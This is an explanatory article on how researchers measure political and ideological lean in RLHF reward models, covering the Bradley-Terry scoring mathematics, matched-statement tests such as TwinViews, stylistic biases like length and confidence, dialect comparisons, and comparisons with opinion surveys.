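# Measuring political and ideological axes inside reward models

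## What a reward model computes and what a political axis in it would be

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Companies that build chatbots train it on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, then adjust a language model until its answers score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can respond to users' questions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. In the last step the score replaces a human judge, so a bias in the score can pass into the chatbot, whose users never see the reward model.

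Researchers who study the politics of reward models ask whether the scores favour one side, whether a model represents politics internally, and whether that representation affects the score. Because of how the model computes the score, a yes to one of these questions does not settle the others.

### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label that records which answer an annotator preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, which was more accurate,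 longer, and more cautious. The label does not record which of these qualities led to that choice.

To get from labels to scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the probability that A beats B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If one writes each strength as e raised to a score r, the formula becomes

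P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training then looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable. For one preference pair with prompt x, the quantity to minimise (the loss) is

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

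The loss is about 0.13 when the preferred answer scores two points higher than the other answer, and about 2.13 when it scores two points lower. In the second case, training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's.

The network that produces the score is a modified language model. Developers take a base model, or a version of it that they have already fine-tuned, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and attach a small linear layer in its place. The network reads the prompt and the answer together. At the last token (a word or piece of a word) it arrives at a list of numbers called the hidden state, h, which holds 4,096 numbers in a typical model of eight billion parameters. The score is then

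r = w·h + b.

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. w is also a direction in the space of hidden states. Moving h in that direction raises the score, and moving h at right angles to it leaves the score unchanged. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for looking inside reward models, treats w as the natural axis for every question about what such a model computes. However, ArmoRM, one of the two models Nadaf tested, has no single w, because it scores answers on 19 separate objectives and weights them differently depending on the prompt. For ArmoRM, the library uses the average of the 19 directions instead.

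For an ordinary reward model, the difference between two scores is w·(h(A) − h(B)), because the constant b cancels. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting w with the hidden states held fixed amounts to a logistic regression on differences between feature vectors. In practice, developers train the rest of the network along with w, so h changes too.

### What the scores leave undetermined

Adding a term f(x) that depends only on the prompt to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged, because both answers in a preference pair share the prompt and the difference between their scores stays the same. Preference pairs therefore cannot show which version of the scores is right, no matter how many are collected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by such a term.

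If a reward model gives 6 to an answer about abortion and 2 to an answer about tariffs, the four-point difference can't be used to infer its political preferences, because the two prompts may add different offsets to the scores. Scores for a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to the same prompt can be compared, but *ResponseRank* (2025) cautions that comparisons are meaningful only between items or features connected by similar comparisons in the training data. If a reward model's preference pairs never set a left-leaning answer against a right-leaning one, the model will still score both, but the difference between the scores will reflect how the network generalises rather than an annotator's judgement of such a pair.

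Doubling every score changes the predictions. It turns a lead of 0.5, which means a 62% chance of winning, into a lead of 1, which means a 73% chance.

### From the score to the trained model

In the last step of RLHF the developer looks for a language model with a high average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, multiplied by a constant β. This problem has an exact solution:

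trained(y | x) = base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The left side is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x. On the right, base(y | x) is the probability under the starting model, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding a term f(x) that depends only on the prompt to the reward multiplies the numerator for every answer by exp(f(x) / β). It also multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so the term cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove this and the matching result for preferences.

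Papers write this constant differently. Liu and colleagues call it τ. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write exp(β·r), so their β is one divided by the β above, and a large value means strong optimisation rather than weak, as it does in Rafailov's version. From here on, β always divides the reward, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

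Comparing two answers to one prompt removes Z(x) altogether:

trained(A) / trained(B) = base(A) / base(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

Suppose the starting model gives A and B equal probability and A scores 0.5 higher. With β = 1, training raises the odds in favour of A to 1.65 to 1, a probability of 62%. With β = 0.1, the odds rise to about 148 to 1, or 99%. A small lean in the scores can therefore strongly affect the trained model if the penalty is weak. The result also depends on the starting model. If it had favoured B by 3 to 1, the trained model would still favour B at β = 1, by about 1.8 to 1. Real training only approximates the formula, so these figures describe its target.

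In *Reward Model Perspectives*, an audit of the opinions that reward models favour, Elle (2025) says that any two reward models with the same preference rankings will lead to the same outcome in training. Under the formula, this is true only in the limit where β approaches zero and all the probability moves to the top-scoring answer. At other values of β, the size of the differences between scores matters too, so an audit that reports only rankings omits part of what shapes the trained model.

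### Lean, encoding and use

A reward model leans politically if, across many matched texts, it consistently scores those from one side higher than those from the other. Anyone who can run the model can test for a lean, because it is defined by the model's outputs. Researchers have measured a left lean in several released reward models.

A reward model encodes politics if a text's political position can be read from the model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes the text. Researchers typically test this with a probe, a simple model trained to predict a label from activations. We should expect some encoding in any capable model. A reward model starts out as a language model and inherits its representations, as Christian and colleagues stress, and a language model that could not tell a socialist's speech from a libertarian's would be worse at predicting how either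 continues. Finding politics in the activations is therefore weak evidence that the reward model's score depends on it.

The claim that a reward model uses its encoding of politics is causal. It means that changing the political content of the model's activations, while holding everything else fixed, changes the score.

The linear output makes it possible to state exactly how the lean relates to the activations. Take a set of left-leaning texts and a set of matched right-leaning texts. The reward gap is the mean score of the first set minus the mean score of the second. Since each score is w·h + b, and the average of w·h over a set of texts equals w times the average h,

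reward gap = (w·mean h(left) + b) − (w·mean h(right) + b) = w·(mean h(left) − mean h(right)).

This holds exactly for any reward model with a linear output, however complicated its earlier layers are. The gap depends on how the two sets of texts differ on average in the last hidden state and on how much weight w gives to each difference. The differences that receive weight need not include political ones.

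### A two-dimensional example

A hypothetical reward model has a hidden state with only two coordinates. The first encodes politics, with every left-leaning text at +1 and every right-leaning text at −1, so the two sides are 2 units apart. The second encodes style, meaning the clarity, tone and polish that annotators tend to like. Three versions of this model cover the possibilities that an audit most needs to distinguish.

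| Case | w (politics, style) | Mean left minus mean right | Reward gap | Does the score use politics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | 0 | No |
| B | (0, 1) | (2, 0.5) | 0.5 | No |
| C | (0.25, 1) | (2, 0) | 0.5 | Yes |

In case A, the two sides write equally well and the score depends only on style, so the gap is 0·2 + 1·0 = 0. A probe trained on the first coordinate would still classify every text correctly. The model encodes politics perfectly, but its score does not use that information or favor either side.

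Case B keeps the same weights, but the left-leaning texts are half a unit better on style, perhaps because their author hedged more or wrote longer sentences. The gap is now 0·2 + 1·0.5 = 0.5. In case C the styles are equal again, but politics has a weight of 0.25 in the score, so the gap is 0.25·2 + 1·0 = 0.5.

Someone who sees only the average scores cannot tell case B from case C. If an editor rewrote the right-leaning texts to match the left-leaning ones in style, the gap would vanish in case B but stay at 0.5 in case C. Training a language model on the scores from case B would not favour a left-leaning answer over an equally polished right-leaning one, whereas in case C the right-leaning answer always scores half a point lower.

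A gap of zero doesn't prove neutrality either. A model with weights of (−0.25, 1) penalises left-leaning content. On the texts of case B, where the left-leaning texts have better style, its gap is −0.25·2 + 1·0.5 = 0. The penalty on politics and the bonus for style cancel, so judged by the gap alone, the model looks like case A.

By the Bradley-Terry formula, a left-leaning text that scores higher than a right-leaning one by the average gap of 0.5 should win with probability σ(0.5), or about 62%. This conversion applies only to the average gap, which can hide large differences between topics. If the gap is +3 on half the topics and −2 on the other half, the mean is still 0.5, but the left-leaning text wins 95% of the time on the first half and 12% on the second, or 54% overall.

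Raw score gaps can't be compared directly between models either. On pairs that test helpfulness, Nadaf measured a typical difference between preferred and rejected answers of 6.4 points in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a widely studied open reward model, and 0.08 in ArmoRM, along its averaged direction. A political gap of 0.5 would be less than a tenth of the typical helpfulness difference in Skywork but about six times that difference in ArmoRM.

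### Why the weights alone do not separate the cases

In the toy example, the weight on politics is the first entry of w, but real hidden states have no coordinate labelled "politics", so a researcher has to estimate a political axis. One standard way is to average the activations over left-leaning texts and subtract the average over right-leaning texts. The researcher then checks whether the result points the same way as w. If the activations come from the last hidden state and the texts are the ones behind the reward gap, this check adds no information, because the dot product of w with that difference is the reward gap, as derived above. In case B, the estimated axis would be (2, 0.5) and its dot product with w would be 0.5, so the researcher might report that w points partly to the left, although the weight on politics is zero.

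The problem also occurs outside toy models. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) compared directions fitted to preference data with directions for eleven named concepts, each derived from contrasting texts. The concept directions shifted depending on which language model had written the texts, and the shifts were larger than the alignments the researchers were trying to measure. This is roughly what we would expect if the directions reflect the writer's habits as well as the concept. A political axis built from texts by a single author or model may have the same flaw.

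The vector w is also only the last step of the computation. An earlier layer might represent an argument as badly reasoned because it leans right, which would give it a low value on style in the final hidden state. At the last layer, this would look like case B, with no weight on politics and a difference in style. But changing the political content at the earlier layer would change the score, so the model would count as using politics. The definition of use therefore refers to an intervention on the activations, and inspecting w is not a substitute for one.

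Nadaf has evidence that the two approaches give different results in practice. Using about 695 preference pairs per model, Nadaf computed how much each component of the network adds to the score along w, then swapped that component's activations between the preferred and rejected answers to see how far the score moved. The rank correlation between the two measures across components averaged −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM, so the first measure was a poor guide to the second. The pairs concerned helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, so this is not direct evidence about politics, but there is no obvious reason to expect the measures to agree better on political pairs.

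### What "left" and "right" measure

The example treated politics as a single coordinate. Most research on language models does the same, and it uses the American left-right axis, where "left" means roughly liberal and Democratic and "right" means conservative and Republican.

The best-known numerical version is DW-NOMINATE, a scale that Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed from the 1980s onwards. According to *About the project* on Voteview, the academic site that publishes the scores, the procedure maps legislators so that those with similar voting records are close together. It uses only the votes, not the text of speeches or bills. For most of American history, the main dimension has run from liberal to conservative. A second dimension captures divisions within the parties, at various times over slavery, currency, nativism, civil rights and lifestyle issues. Kim, Evans and Schein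 (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, used the first dimension as the target for their probes. It runs from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), the reverse of the signs in the example above.

These scores reflect more than belief. The explanatory page *Do the coordinates represent ideology?* lists pressure from party organisations and constituents' demands among the probable influences on them. When the parties disagree about several matters at once, the first dimension blends them all. The method also does not distinguish protest votes from other votes, so legislators such as Bernie Sanders or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez can receive scores that observers do not expect. A probe that predicts DW-NOMINATE well may be detecting ideology, party membership or a mixture of the two.

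Many political scientists doubt that one dimension is enough. Feldman and Johnston (2014), in *Understanding the determinants of political ideology*, argue that accounting for people's views on domestic policy takes at least two dimensions, one economic and one social. Gidron and Tichelbaecker (2025), in *The European ideological space in voters' own words*, describe a broad consensus on an economic and a cultural dimension in Western democracies. In their own surveys in ten countries, however, different groups of voters gave the two dimensions different meanings.

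The American pattern, in which cultural and economic conservatism tend to coincide, is unusual outside the West. *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (2017) paired three cultural attitudes (on sexual morality, immigration and women's work) with two economic ones (on welfare and the ownership of business), using 229 national surveys of more than 325,000 people in 99 countries. Depending on the pair, right-wing cultural views went together with right-wing economic views in 7% to 21% of countries, and with left-wing economic views in 34% to 58%. The American pattern was most common among politically engaged people in developed and relatively progressive countries.

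So a single political axis may be the wrong thing to look for in a reward model. A model could favour left-leaning answers by half a point on cultural questions and right-leaning answers by half a point on economic ones. Its average reward gap would be zero over equal numbers of cultural and economic questions.

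## Scoring matched political statements

The most direct way to test a reward model for political lean is to write pairs of statements that take opposite sides of an issue and compare the scores it gives them. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) ran the first such test in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. All three released reward models they tested gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. To their surprise, so did nearly all the reward models they themselves trained on plain facts. The models date from around 2023 and are weak by current standards, but nobody appears to have published a rerun on newer ones.

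### TwinViews and the three released models

Few large sets of political statements matched by topic existed, so the team used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, to generate one, which they named TwinViews-13k. The model wrote 13,855 pairs in batches of 50 and labeled each pair with a topic. In one of the better matched pairs, the left-leaning statement is "Increase regulations on businesses to protect consumers and the environment" and the right-leaning one is "Reduce regulations on businesses to promote innovation and economic growth".

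Two of the researchers read random samples and found no statement that was apolitical or on the wrong side. They also had Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, classify every statement as liberal or conservative. On average, it gave left-leaning statements a 0.814 probability of being liberal, but right-leaning statements only a 0.645 probability of being conservative. The right-leaning statements were therefore harder for Gemma to recognise. Some of the odd cases expressed a conservative idea in liberal vocabulary, such as a statement that parents should be free to choose early education that fits their values.

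The smallest of the three released reward models came from the OpenAssistant project and was built on DeBERTa, an older type of language model with under half a billion parameters. The other two were a model with three billion parameters from a project called RAFT, and UltraRM, with 13 billion. For each one, Fulay and colleagues divided the difference between the two sides' mean scores by the pooled standard deviation, which is the typical spread of scores within a side:

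d = (mean score of left − mean score of right) / pooled standard deviation.

Dividing by the spread makes models comparable even when their raw scores are on different scales. The result was positive for all three models and larger for the larger models.

This measure does not account for how the statements are paired. If the left-leaning statement scores 0.5 points higher than its counterpart in every pair, but scores vary between topics enough to make the standard deviation 2, then d is only 0.25. That looks like two heavily overlapping groups, even though the left-leaning statement always wins. Reporting the share of pairs that each side wins would also be useful.

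### How the lean varies by topic

To see where the lean was strongest, Fulay and colleagues fitted one linear regression to the scores from all three released models. In simplified form it is

score = model effect + topic effect + (m + i)·R,

where R is 1 for a right-leaning statement and 0 for a left-leaning one. The main effect, m, is the same for every topic, and the interaction, i, differs by topic. On any given topic, then, right-leaning statements score m + i points more than left-leaning ones. This is the reward gap with its sign reversed, so a negative sum means a left lean. The main effect for the released models is −0.516, which gives these sums for nine of the 15 topics in the regression table:

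| Topic | Interaction (i) | Right minus left (m + i) |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −0.855 | −1.371 |
| Animal rights | −0.843 | −1.359 |
| Infrastructure | −0.566 | −1.082 |
| Renewable energy | −0.344 | −0.860 |
| Gun control | −0.199 | −0.715 |
| Healthcare | −0.028 | −0.544 |
| Death penalty | +0.033 | −0.483 |
| Immigration | +0.167 | −0.349 |
| Taxation | +0.641 | +0.125 |

A positive interaction means that the lean on a topic is less to the left than on the regression's baseline topic. Fulay and colleagues describe it as marking a topic where conservative statements score higher, but immigration has a positive interaction and still leans left by 0.349 points. Taxation is the only one of the 15 topics that leans right. The paper also lists the death penalty among the topics where the lean is weakest or reversed. This is true of the models trained on facts, but the released models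 lean left on the death penalty by 0.483 points, about as much as on the baseline topic.

Even the reversal on taxation is uncertain, because the taxation gap is only 0.125 and its standard error is about 0.12. That standard error can be estimated from those of the main effect (0.139) and the taxation interaction (0.182). The interaction is the difference between the taxation gap and the baseline gap. These gaps come from different statements, so the interaction's variance should be roughly the sum of their variances, which gives √(0.182² − 0.139²) ≈ 0.12 for the taxation gap. The safest reading is that the released models were roughly neutral on taxes. By the same calculation, the climate gap has a standard error of about 0.16 and is far from zero.

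The regression also pools three models, and its model effect removes differences in their average scores but not in their spread. The model with the most widely spread scores therefore has the most influence on the coefficients, and the table could describe that model well and the other two badly.

Still, the left lean is well over a point on climate and there is none on taxes, a big difference that a single left-right score would hide. The pattern also doesn't fit a simple split between cultural and economic issues, because the released models lean left by 0.6 to 0.7 points on both the minimum wage and labour unions, which are economic issues.

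### Reward models trained on facts

Annotators have political views, so human preferences are an obvious suspect for the lean. To take them out of the picture, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones. They started from Pythia, a family of base models with public pretraining data, in sizes of 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They used four datasets:

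- TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to elicit common falsehoods.
- FEVER, which contains claims about people, places and other entities, based on Wikipedia.
- SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions.
- A new set of 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini. MIT News, in *Study: Some language reward models exhibit political bias*, gives as examples that the British Museum is in London (true) and that the Danube is the longest river in Africa (false).

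The team trained reward models of three sizes on four datasets, with five runs per combination on different random splits of the data, and then used them to score the TwinViews statements. The left-leaning statements had the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations.

The researchers found little political content in the factual datasets that might explain the lean, and they removed what they found before training. They searched for political keywords and read the matches, which showed some political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets. SciQ, for instance, had 35 examples about climate change, including one that attributes recent warming to human actions. GPT-3.5 then classified 1,000 examples from each dataset and also found little. The lean in 11 of 12 cases therefore comes from models that never saw the removed examples during this training.

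Wording could also explain the lean. If words like "no" and "not" are more common both in false statements and in right-leaning ones, a reward model could learn to give negation lower scores and would then seem to lean left. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each dataset, based only on which words and sequences of up to three words occur in a text. Any lean it shows must therefore come from vocabulary and short phrases. The classifier leaned much as the Pythia models did on the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, so wording is a likely explanation there. Its results had no clear relationship to those of the Pythia models on the other three datasets.

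That is decent evidence against the simplest version of the wording explanation, but a count of short phrases would miss some kinds of style, such as an optimistic tone or a habit of sweeping generalisation. The classifier also has to transfer from science questions to political slogans, which share few phrases, so it might not show a lean even if style mattered.

The topic results offer only limited support for the idea that the left-leaning statements are simply more accurate. For the fact-trained models, the main effect is −0.050, and adding the interactions gives −0.066 on climate change, where accuracy should matter most. The largest lean is on labour unions (−0.232), where disagreement is mostly about policy and values. These models also lean right on the death penalty (+0.151) and slightly right on taxation (+0.031). By the rough calculation above, both reversals are larger than chance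 would easily produce.

*Identifying Political Bias in AI*, in Communications of the ACM, mentions two other possibilities. Perhaps no dataset is fully objective, however carefully curated. Or perhaps the base model already associates truth with certain political positions, and training on facts strengthens the association. The second is a version of the claim that reward models inherit values from pretraining. Flipping the labels, so that false statements count as better, would help test it. If the lean then moved to the right, the association between truth and the left would be real, whatever its origin, but if it stayed on the left, the lean would have little to do with truth. Fulay and colleagues report no such control.

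The 11 cases are also not independent, because every model in the experiment shares Pythia's pretraining data and every score comes from the same GPT-3.5 statements. A quirk in either could bias all the results in the same direction.

### Does the lean grow with size?

Fulay and colleagues report that larger models lean further left, both among the released models and among those trained on facts. The evidence from the released models is weak because there are only three of them, and the lean of three models would increase with size by chance one time in six. The three also differ in base model, preference data and training method, as the researchers acknowledge, and any of these differences could explain the trend.

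The Pythia comparison is better because the three sizes share their pretraining data and learn from the same facts. The lean usually grew with size there too. However, the team updated all the parameters of the smallest model but trained the two larger ones with a method that needs less compute and adds a small set of new parameters, so the smallest model differs from the others in training method as well as size. The published comparison also uses raw average scores. A larger model may separate true from false statements more sharply and so spread all its scores more widely. The political gap would then grow in points even if left-leaning statements outscored their right-leaning counterparts no more often than in a smaller model.

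### Differences between the sides other than politics

The design relies on matched statements differing in little besides politics. Fulay and colleagues write that they instructed GPT-3.5 to keep each pair similar in style and length, but the prompt in their appendix specifies only left-leaning and right-leaning pairs in a fixed format. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out a systematic difference in style.

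Some of the sample pairs show how such a difference might look. On clean energy, the left-leaning statement is a hopeful prediction of jobs and a sustainable future, while its counterpart is a complaint: "Government subsidies for clean energy distort the market and waste taxpayer money". On LGBTQ+ rights, the left-leaning statement is a call for equal protection for everyone, while its counterpart is an objection to a group's rights. A reward model trained to favour pleasant and harmless answers might prefer the first statement in each pair because of its tone, which would be case B from the previous section. The regulation pair quoted earlier is much closer to a fair comparison because both statements end with a benefit.

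Reward models are sensitive to many features unrelated to the merits of an answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that state-of-the-art reward models have biases involving length, overconfidence, agreement with the user, the order of answers and the style of particular language models, among others. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) reports that a leading Skywork model often gives higher scores to answers with redundant spacing.

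Length is the best known of these biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the OpenAssistant model that Fulay and colleagues used. For each school maths problem, they prepared a wrong answer averaging about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct one at 477. The OpenAssistant model did no better than chance when both answers were of normal length, but it usually scored the correct answer higher when that answer was padded. Several of the newer models were more likely to score the wrong answer higher when the correct one was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers curating the training data to remove the preference for length, which seems to have overcorrected.

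If the statements on one side of TwinViews are longer, the length difference could raise the reward gap in one model and lower it in another. The effect might also be larger than the length difference suggests. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) tracked reward models through training and found that the examples they learned most easily were mostly ones where length predicted the preferred answer. When the models were confidently wrong, it was usually because they had relied on length.

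A second concern is that reward models may favor confident wording. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored blunt wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. A political statement that opens with "should" or "must" may therefore score higher than one that concedes a point, regardless of which side it supports.

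It also matters that a language model wrote the statements. Fein and colleagues measured whether scores rise or fall when a text is more typical of one language model than of others. The correlations were weak on average, around 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value for individual language models. Even though GPT-3.5 wrote both sides of TwinViews, this would matter if it wrote the left-leaning statements in its usual voice and the right-leaning ones as a kind of impersonation. Gemma had more difficulty recognising the right-leaning statements, which is compatible with that explanation.

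Finally, Fulay and colleagues scored statements without a prompt. This avoids one bias, because reward models tend to favour answers that agree with the user, and a bare statement has no user to agree with. When Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that the models could otherwise answer, the models favoured the user's suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. But a bare statement is also unlike almost anything in the training data, and small changes in framing can change scores substantially. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, scored sentences that differed only in the gender of a pronoun, with and without an explicit instruction to complete the text. The instruction reversed between 9% and 32% of the individual comparisons. On a separate test of stereotypes, it changed one model's overall preference from anti-stereotypical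 to stereotypical. A political lean measured on bare statements may therefore not appear when the model scores answers to a user's question.

### The same design applied to dialect

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) shows how much these choices can matter. It compares scores for texts in White Mainstream English, the variety that schools and employers tend to treat as standard, with scores for the same content in African American Language. Dialect is a cultural rather than a political difference, but the pairs follow the same logic. The study tested 17 reward models with two kinds of text.

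The first kind came from RewardBench, a standard benchmark of prompts with a better and a worse answer. The team removed the programming tasks and used software to convert the remaining 1,843 examples into African American Language by applying rules of grammar and spelling. All 17 models scored the mainstream versions higher, with effect sizes (d) from 0.44 to 1.03. Their accuracy at picking the better answer also fell by four percentage points on average when both answers were in African American Language, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. Even when the prompt was in African American Language, every model scored the mainstream answer higher.

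The second kind of text consisted of 2,365 pairs in which people had translated real African American Language, mostly from Twitter, into mainstream English. Because these texts were not answers, the researchers left the prompt empty. The consistent preference disappeared, with six models scoring the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scoring the African American versions higher, and two showing no significant difference. The effect sizes for the mainstream versions ranged from −0.65 to 0.34.

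It is hard to know which result to believe. The automatic translations may have scored lower because they sound unnatural rather than because of their dialect, since African American speakers rated similar translations about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The human translations read better, but they are social media posts with no prompt. Mire and colleagues say it is unclear how an empty prompt affects the scores, so they put more weight on the benchmark texts. Changing the source and format of the pairs reversed the apparent preference of nine of the 17 models. TwinViews shares a weakness with each version, because its statements were written by a machine and have no prompt. Nobody has yet checked its results against pairs written by people.

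### Newer reward models

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the recent test most similar to TwinViews, addresses several of these problems. It matched real users' questions from PRISM to statements from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs. For each question, GPT-4o wrote two answers with opposite values, such as for and against immigration, then rewrote them in 16 styles covering every combination of verbose or concise, hard or easy to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold. Since each stance appears in every style, a gap between the stances' scores cannot come from any of those four features. This separates case B from case C far better than a single pair of statements can.

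The researchers tested two Skywork reward models and four general language models acting as judges. Without any information about the user, the reward models favoured secular over traditional values, so a cultural lean can appear even when style is controlled for. They also favoured verbose and confident answers. When the researchers described a user's values and preferred style, then offered a choice between an answer that matched the values and one that matched the style, the models tended to choose the one that matched the style.

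This is at best a partial replication, because secular values are not the same as left-wing politics and the benchmark has only 24 questions. The preference for verbose answers also seems at odds with the penalty for padding that Fein and colleagues found in recent Skywork models. Perhaps extra words lower the score of a maths solution but raise the score of an answer about family or religion. If so, an auditor would have to measure the length bias on political texts instead of reusing a correction from another domain.

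Ghazaryan and Dönmez ran the widest recent comparison, with 27 models, though they tested social stereotypes rather than politics. Their results confirm that an average can hide opposite leanings. In one test, the models chose between a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of a text. The Skywork model they studied preferred the anti-stereotypical option 49% of the time overall, which looks neutral, but the figure was 36% for gender, 42% for professions, 57% for race and 60% for religion.

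They also found that two tests of the same bias can disagree. Of the five models they examined closely, ArmoRM showed the least bias between male and female pronouns in otherwise identical sentences, with almost no preference for either. But on the stereotype test, it favored the stereotypical option on gender more strongly than the other four did. A reward model could likewise show no gap on TwinViews and a clear one on political statements from another source.

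## Comparing reward scores with opinion surveys

Pollsters record what share of each group chose each answer, so opinion surveys can show which real people share a reward model's preferences. Matched statements show only which side the model scores higher. Elle compared seven released reward models with survey answers and found the closest agreement with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Agreement was poor with groups at the ideological extremes. These results are hard to reconcile with the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found, but the step that turns scores into opinions may explain much of the difference.

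### From scores to opinions

The main benchmark is OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) introduced it to test language models. Elle used 493 of the questions, with answers from 60 groups that differ in age, income, region, party, ideology and seven other traits.

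One question asks whether it will be good or bad for the country if racial minorities make up most of the population by 2050. The reward model reads the question, a numbered list of the options, and then a single option as the answer, such as "A very good thing". Elle repeats this for every option except refusals, so a question with five options produces five scores. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

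share of option a = e^r(a) / (sum of e^r(c) over all options c).

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, and offsets from the question cancel here too.

The next step is to measure how far these shares lie from a group's answers. When the options have an order, Elle uses the Wasserstein distance, which counts how much of the total has to move and how many steps it has to go. If F(k) is the combined share of the first k options, then for N options

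Wasserstein distance = |F_model(1) − F_group(1)| + … + |F_model(N−1) − F_group(N−1)|.

The largest possible value is N − 1, when the model puts everything on the first option and the group puts everything on the last. For options without an order, Elle uses the Jensen-Shannon distance. It compares both distributions, P and Q, with their average M = (P + Q)/2 by means of the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL):

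Jensen-Shannon distance = √(½·KL(P‖M) + ½·KL(Q‖M)).

Its largest value is 1 if the logarithms are in base 2. Either way, the final measure is

agreement = average over questions of (1 − distance / largest possible distance),

which runs from 0 to 1. The paper calls it alignment.

Elle also applied the method to PRISM, the international feedback dataset, using the Jensen-Shannon distance. PRISM is less suited to measuring opinions because its participants rated chatbots' answers. The paper describes only briefly how it converts those conversations into multiple-choice questions, so OpinionQA is the clearer test.

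### Which groups come closest

Elle published the results in November 2025 but ran the models between March and November 2024. The models were not strong even then. In the original results of *RewardBench* (2024), where random guessing scores 50, six of the seven scored between 45.4 and 71.4. The five newer models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined closely score between 83.2 and 95.0.

| Reward model | Agreement with all PRISM respondents | *RewardBench* score |
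|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 0.930 | 62.2 |
| Starling | 0.893 | 71.4 |
| UltraRM | 0.887 | 68.2 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.853 | – |
| OpenAssistant Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.833 | 69.5 |
| PairRM | 0.809 | 59.2 |
| Beaver | 0.732 | 45.4 |

The choice of model affected agreement more than the choice of group did. Elle suggests that more capable models might agree better with people in general, but the table supports this only weakly. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.6, which is easy to get by chance with six models, and the model with the highest agreement has a middling benchmark score. PairRM is also unusual because its developers built it to compare two answers side by side rather than score one alone.

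Elle then ranked the 60 OpinionQA groups by their agreement with each model. The rankings were similar across models, with a mean rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 among income groups, 0.83 among political party groups and 0.69 among ideological groups. People with family incomes under $30,000 and people who gave their party as "Other" tended to rank high, while the ideological extremes and certain religious groups ranked low. The correlations for region (0.45) and education (0.42) were much lower, so the finding about Southerners and less educated people describes an average over models that often disagreed.

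The evidence for a shared ranking is weaker on PRISM, where the correlations within traits run from 0.08 to 0.66. Elle reports the same Friedman test statistic, 295.7, for both datasets. The test checks whether groups' ranks differ more than they would by chance. The number almost certainly belongs to OpinionQA, and its use for PRISM looks like a copying error. With seven models and 60 groups, dividing it by 7·59 gives 0.716, which implies a mean rank correlation of (7·0.716 − 1)/6 = 0.67, matching the OpinionQA figure.

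All these results also depend on one prompt format. Elle tried other formats on a single question, about whether robots or computers will take over the respondent's work, and found no significant change in how the models ranked the options. One question is weak evidence that format doesn't matter. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed the prompt on a test of everyday moral judgement, the accuracy of one leading reward model rose from 39% to nearly 100%. Even a stable ranking would not show that the results are stable, because the softmax depends on how far apart the scores are.

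### Why a left-leaning model might match divided groups

UltraRM appears in both studies. It scored left-leaning statements higher on TwinViews, but it is also one of the seven models whose rankings put the ideological extremes near the bottom. Differences between the models therefore can't fully explain why the studies' results differ.

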